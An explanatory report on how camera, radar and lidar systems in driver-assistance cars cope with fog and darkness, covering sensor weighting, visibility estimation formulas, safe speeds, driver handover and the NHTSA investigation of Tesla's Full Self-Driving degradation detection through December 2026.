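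Many modern systems learn from training data how much weight to give each sensor. If that data contains little fog, the network may keep relying on the camera when fog degrades the image. Li and colleagues' simulations offer some evidence of this, because adding fog only to the camera images clearly lowered the pass rate of TF++, a camera–lidar system.

A simpler design applies a fixed rule when the sensors disagree. For example, if a camera missed 40% of pedestrians and a radar independently missed 20%, a car that braked when either sensor detected a pedestrian would fail to brake for 8% of them, but it would also brake for both sensors' false alarms. If both sensors had to agree, false alarms would be rare, but the car would fail to brake for 52% of pedestrians. The Honda that kept hitting the dummy in reflective clothing may have required both sensors to agree.

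### The case for cameras alone

Tesla stopped using radar in its driver-assistance system in 2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk as saying that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He also argued that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution. Supporters of this approach add that conflicting sensors create ambiguity and that extra hardware costs money.

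Adding a noisy radar to a camera can make distance estimates worse if the software weights the two sensors badly. If the camera's typical distance error is 2 m and the radar's is 6 m, a plain average has an error of 3.2 m, worse than the camera alone. Weighting by inverse variance gives 1.9 m, slightly better than the camera alone. A noisy sensor therefore does no harm if the software weights it according to its actual error. In fog, the camera can become the noisier sensor, because its errors grow while the radar's hardly change.

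The argument that radar creates ambiguity when it disagrees with the camera has some support from braking tests in darkness. The best car in Kidd and Spivey's study, the Subaru, probably had only cameras, and adding radar to weak software does not guarantee better braking. In dense fog, though, removing the radar only hides the disagreement, because no other sensor is left to detect a pedestrian the camera misses.

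Comparing cameras with human eyes sets a low standard, because people also hit pedestrians in fog and darkness. The comparison also assumes that the software interprets images as well as a driver does. Drivers noticed oncoming cars 1.7 s before the camera system did, which suggests that the software did not match them in that test. Where fog removes nearly all the contrast, eyes and ordinary cameras both fail. At V = 13 m, the thermal camera detected a pedestrian that neither would probably have found.

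Jalopnik says that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. That is true of radar, but Weihmayr and colleagues' measurements show that it is not true of lidar in dense fog. A camera-only car in dense fog would therefore gain more from radar or a thermal camera than from lidar. The US investigation into crashes involving Tesla's system in poor visibility does not test how the same cars would have done with radar.

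Cost is a weaker reason to leave out radar, which many cars already carry for adaptive cruise control, than to leave out lidar or thermal cameras. A manufacturer can avoid the expense of extra sensors by making the car drive more slowly in fog. If its cameras reliably detect pedestrians from 20 m, the car can stop in time from 46 km/h.

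## Recognising poor visibility while driving and responding to it

If a car's cameras can detect a pedestrian only 30 m ahead, the car can stop in time from 50 km/h but not from 100 km/h. To choose its speed, the car needs degradation detection, a function that recognises while driving when the cameras no longer see well enough. The function should estimate how far the cameras can see, because a fog alarm alone doesn't indicate how much the car should slow down.

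### Measuring fog from the road surface

By day, a single image of a flat road is enough to estimate the visibility V. The road appears in its own shade of grey near the car and fades into the brightness of the fog towards the horizon. The image row where its brightness changes fastest depends on how dense the fog is.

A point on the road at distance d appears n rows below the horizon, where n = f·h/d for a camera with focal length f at height h. Putting this into the fog formula gives the road's brightness in each row:

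I(n) = A + (J − A)·exp(−β·f·h/n)

The brightness changes fastest where the second derivative is zero, at n = β·f·h/2. That row shows the road at a distance of 2/β, or two-thirds of V. Since β = 3/V,

V = 3·f·h/(2n)

For the example camera (f = 1,500 pixels, h = 1.3 m), V is 2,925 divided by n. The last column of the table shows the estimates if the software places the horizon three rows too high or too low, equivalent to a tilt of only 0.11 degrees.

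| True visibility | Row of fastest change, below the horizon | Distance of that row | Estimate with the horizon 3 rows off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 59 | 33 m | 48–53 m |
| 100 m | 29 | 67 m | 91–111 m |
| 200 m | 15 | 133 m | 166–252 m |
| 400 m | 7 | 267 m | 284–678 m |

The method is most accurate in dense fog, where it matters most, but braking can cause large errors. If the car's nose dips by 1 degree, the road moves up the picture by 26 rows, and software that uses a fixed horizon would estimate a visibility of nearly 1 km in fog with V = 100 m. The software therefore has to find the horizon again in every picture.

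The method also needs an unobstructed view of evenly coloured road for a distance of more than two-thirds of V. A lorry 20 m ahead blocks this view. The formula does not work at night, because the headlights do not light the fog evenly.

### Lane markings, learned estimates and other sensors

Lane paint offers a second estimate. If C₁ and C₂ are the differences in brightness between paint and road at distances d₁ and d₂, measured in raw sensor values, then

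V = 3(d₂ − d₁) ÷ ln(C₁/C₂)

In fog with visibility V = 50 m, the example paint differs from the road by 33 grey levels at 10 m and 10 levels at 30 m. A one-level error at 30 m changes the estimated visibility to 46 or 54 m. Worn paint causes a larger error. If wear leaves the farther dash with 20% less contrast than the nearer one on a clear day, the formula gives a visibility of 269 m even though there is no fog.

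Software can avoid this by measuring the same lane-marking dash from 30 m and then from 10 m, so that wear affects both measurements equally. At 100 km/h, the car covers the 20 m between measurements in 0.7 s.

Missing markings are a cruder sign of poor visibility. If a dash that was invisible at 36 m appears at 24 m, fog or darkness probably hid it, but if it never appears, the paint may be worn away. A stored map helps to separate the two cases because it shows which markings the camera should find. Without such a check, a car can be slow to report that it has lost the lane, as the production cars studied by Yang and colleagues often were.

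A neural network can also estimate visibility directly from the whole image. It doesn't need a flat road and can use clues that the formulas don't, such as halos around lamps at night. But it has to learn from images where the visibility is known, and cars rarely record visibility. Images with synthetic fog come with exact values, but they also have all the faults of synthetic fog. A network may also learn to associate fog with incidental features, such as a grey sky.

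Buyers of a visibility estimator should ask for its errors separately at each visibility, because an average over all conditions hides dangerous errors. An error of 100 m hardly matters when visibility is 600 m, but an error of 20 m can be fatal when visibility is 40 m. Buyers should also ask for overestimates and underestimates to be listed separately, because only overestimates make the car drive too fast.

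A car can check its camera against radar when there is traffic. If the camera confirms 95% of the vehicles that radar reports 60 m ahead in clear air, and its misses are independent, the probability that it misses at least four of the next five is about 3 in 100,000. Such a run is therefore strong evidence that something has degraded the camera. The five must be different vehicles, because repeated misses of the same vehicle are not independent.

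Comparing the cameras on a camera-only car can reveal a dirty lens, because dirt usually affects only one of them. The comparison may not reveal fog, which degrades all the forward cameras together.

Darkness is easier to recognise than fog because the camera's exposure time and gain rise to their limits. But the car can't tell from these settings how far away it can detect a pedestrian in dark clothes. It has to use the distance measured in earlier track tests with the same headlights, for the clothing that was hardest to detect.

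### Why confidence scores are not enough

Fog lowers the confidence scores that a detector already produces, but these scores are an unreliable measure of visibility because a pedestrian whom the detector misses gets no score. The output is then the same as for an empty road.

Averaging the confidence scores can hide the fact that a detector is missing road users in fog. Suppose that in clear air it detects four nearby road users with a mean score of 0.9 and six distant ones with a mean of 0.6, giving an overall mean of 0.72. If fog lowers the four nearby scores to 0.8 and the detector misses all six distant road users, the overall mean rises to 0.8. A monitor that tracks only this mean would indicate that perception had improved.

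The night tests by Mahin and colleagues showed that good calibration does not help either. Confidence is more useful when the object is already known to be there. A car ahead that the camera has tracked for ten seconds should not vanish unless it has turned off or gone behind something. If its confidence score falls steadily as it pulls away and the track ends at 40 m, that is the distance at which the system can detect that vehicle in the current conditions. The distance for a pedestrian will be shorter, because a person covers fewer pixels.

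### Turning visibility into a safe speed

The system must first convert its estimate of V into a detection distance. If a detector needs 10% of a pedestrian's clear-air contrast by day, it works up to 0.77·V from the camera, as long as the pedestrian is still large enough in the image. With V = 42 m, that is 32 m from the camera and 30 m from the bumper.

Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives

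v = −a·τ + √(a²τ² + 2a·D)

where D is the detection distance from the bumper. If D is 30 m and the deceleration a is 7 m/s², a car that brakes automatically after 0.5 s can travel at up to 62 km/h. If it relies on a driver who needs 2.5 s to take over and brake, the limit is 34 km/h. The slippery road in the table has an adhesion of 0.4.

| Detection distance | Automatic braking, dry | Driver takeover, dry | Automatic braking, slippery | Driver takeover, slippery |
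|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 32 km/h | 13 km/h | 26 km/h | 12 km/h |
| 20 m | 49 km/h | 24 km/h | 39 km/h | 22 km/h |
| 30 m | 62 km/h | 34 km/h | 49 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 50 m | 83 km/h | 51 km/h | 65 km/h | 44 km/h |
| 80 m | 109 km/h | 73 km/h | 83 km/h | 62 km/h |

Errors in the visibility estimate V cause errors in the car's speed. If the true visibility is 40 m and the car estimates 60 m, it will set its maximum speed at 78 km/h instead of 61. A pedestrian becomes detectable 29 m ahead of the bumper, and the car hits that person at about 53 km/h. Calculating the speed from the low end of the plausible range for V would be more cautious.

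The same calculation sets limits for the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Under these assumptions, a car at 100 km/h needs at least 93 m of visibility if it brakes by itself and 165 m if it depends on the driver to brake. A manufacturer should set the visibility limit for switching the function back on somewhat higher than the limit for switching it off, because drifting fog could otherwise turn it on and off every few seconds.

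### Slowing, warning, handing over or stopping

Of these responses, only slowing down restores the car's margin for braking without the driver, and it has to begin early. A car braking gently at 2 m/s² takes 5.2 s and 118 m to slow from 100 to 62 km/h. If it starts only when the detection distance has already shrunk to 30 m, it drives those 118 m faster than that distance allows. Harder braking shortens the dangerous stretch but surprises the driver behind, who is in the same fog.

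A warning costs almost nothing and leaves the decision to the driver, who may understand the situation better than the system does. However, it does not slow the car, which at 100 km/h travels 69 m in the 2.5 s assumed to pass before the driver brakes. The system also has to warn about the fog before it detects a pedestrian. If it hands over control only when it detects someone 30 m ahead, a car travelling at 62 km/h will hit that person before the driver brakes, because it covers 43 m in 2.5 s.

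The 2.5 s figure applies to a driver who is watching the road. If the driver takes 5 s to respond, the safe speed for a detection distance of 30 m falls to 20 km/h. It is therefore safer for the car to slow down before handing over control, and to keep automatic emergency braking active throughout.

Checking that a driver is ready to take over is harder at night. Tesla's cabin camera tracks the driver's face and eyes but does not monitor attention in poor lighting, according to the owner's manual, as reported by Digital Trends (2026). A system designed to hand control to the driver in the dark needs an infrared lamp in the cabin or another way to check readiness.

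Stopping is the last resort when the driver does not respond. It protects pedestrians ahead but creates an obstacle for traffic behind. A driver approaching from behind at 80 km/h with a response time of 1.5 s needs 69 m to stop, and in fog with V = 50 m may not see the stationary car from that far away. The car should leave the lane before it stops, if it can still detect the edge of the road.

#### The cost of false warnings

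Dense fog is rare, so even an accurate degradation detector can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose one minute of driving in 500 is in dense fog, and the detector recognises 95% of foggy minutes and wrongly reports fog in 1% of clear ones. In 10,000 minutes it gives 19 correct warnings and about 100 false ones. Drivers who receive about five false warnings for every correct one will learn to ignore the warnings.

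Engineers can reduce false warnings by raising the detector's threshold or by waiting until the signs of fog have lasted several seconds. Both choices also delay or suppress correct warnings. At 100 km/h, a car travels 83 m during a 3 s wait, which is farther than it needs to stop.

Using a different threshold for each response is a better compromise. Slowing by 10 km/h when there is no fog is a small nuisance, so weak evidence of fog can justify it. A loud alarm needs stronger evidence, and stopping the car needs the strongest.

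### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a widely sold camera-only system, recognises poor visibility in time. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it continuously. NHTSA opened the preliminary evaluation, PE24031 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024), after four crashes in which cars using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

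NHTSA has since narrowed the alleged defect. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described it as a failure to detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026, NHTSA was describing it as a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The investigation now centres on whether the car recognises that its cameras are impaired, rather than on how often it misses pedestrians in fog.

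#### Nine crashes and late warnings

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The closing document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes, including the one that killed the pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash.

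Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A monitoring program can detect a lost track, as described above, but a camera-only monitor has no sign of a vehicle that FSD never detected.

Tesla introduced its degradation detection system when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars.

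By that account, the update would apparently not have changed six of the crashes. An effect on a crash could also mean only that the warning would have come earlier, not that the car would have stopped. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA extended the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles. Its opening document for the engineering analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), raises concerns about both the original and updated versions of Tesla's degradation detection system. It lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

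The count of nine cannot be turned into a crash rate because nobody has published how far the cars drove in fog, glare or dust. The count may also be too low, as NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. The investigation is still open and has not established a defect, and NHTSA can still close it without a recall.

The published summaries also do not group the nine crashes by whether they involved glare, fog or dust. This matters because a remedy for glare may do little for fog.

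Darkness is mostly outside the investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear", and a footnote gives darkness as an example of a condition that headlights may clear. Low beams clear darkness only partly, so the investigation could miss a serious night-time weakness, such as failing to detect someone in dark clothes on a clear, unlit road.

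#### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

The information request of 2 July 2026 contains 24 numbered items, several of which would be good questions for any supplier. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue a warning and to disengage. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 m during each second of delay. Tesla must also list the conditions that the system cannot recognise and give its maximum detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, a list that also omits darkness.

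NHTSA asked Tesla how many times each of two versions of its software for detecting vision failure warned correctly, warned falsely, missed a failure, and correctly gave no warning. These counts would show whether Tesla reduced false warnings but increased missed failures. Another item in the request concerns the same trade-off in updates meant to prevent unnecessary braking.

NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. The change might make false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking away can easily miss a silent yellow message. Without test results, nobody outside Tesla can judge whether drivers now take over more slowly.

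Tesla's advertising can affect the same delay, since a driver who trusts the system in fog has less reason to watch the road. NHTSA told Tesla to check the accuracy of statements including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, had already objected to a planned function that would encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD.

In the item that drew most attention, NHTSA asked for messages, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

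Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches situations that cameras miss. Electrek is guessing from the document's title and admits that it does not know the contents. The document could describe radar's value in a few cases without showing that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. If it includes fog tests, they would be better evidence about camera-only driving than anything either side has published.

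Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA asked for a technical description, the test results and the software versions that use it, and whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash. Even if the claim is true for glare, it does not apply to fog, because counting photons more precisely does not remove fog's veil of scattered light.

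#### Status in December 2026

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 items, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and unnecessary braking. Answers to the items on detection distances, warning delays and the softened alert were still due in August.

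No answers from Tesla, recall or decision to close the investigation appear to have been made public by December. Tesla may have replied confidentially, since federal rules allow it to request confidentiality for business information. After a crash on 13 October, Digital Trends still described the investigation as under way. It also reported a driver's account, not independently confirmed, that FSD failed to slow for a railway crossing in fog.

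Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to selected owners on 21 November. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list better speed handling in bad weather but no change to visibility warnings. They also include less strict attention monitoring in the faster driving profiles. A driver who looks away for longer is likely to need more than 2.5 s to take over, and the higher speed leaves less time to do it.
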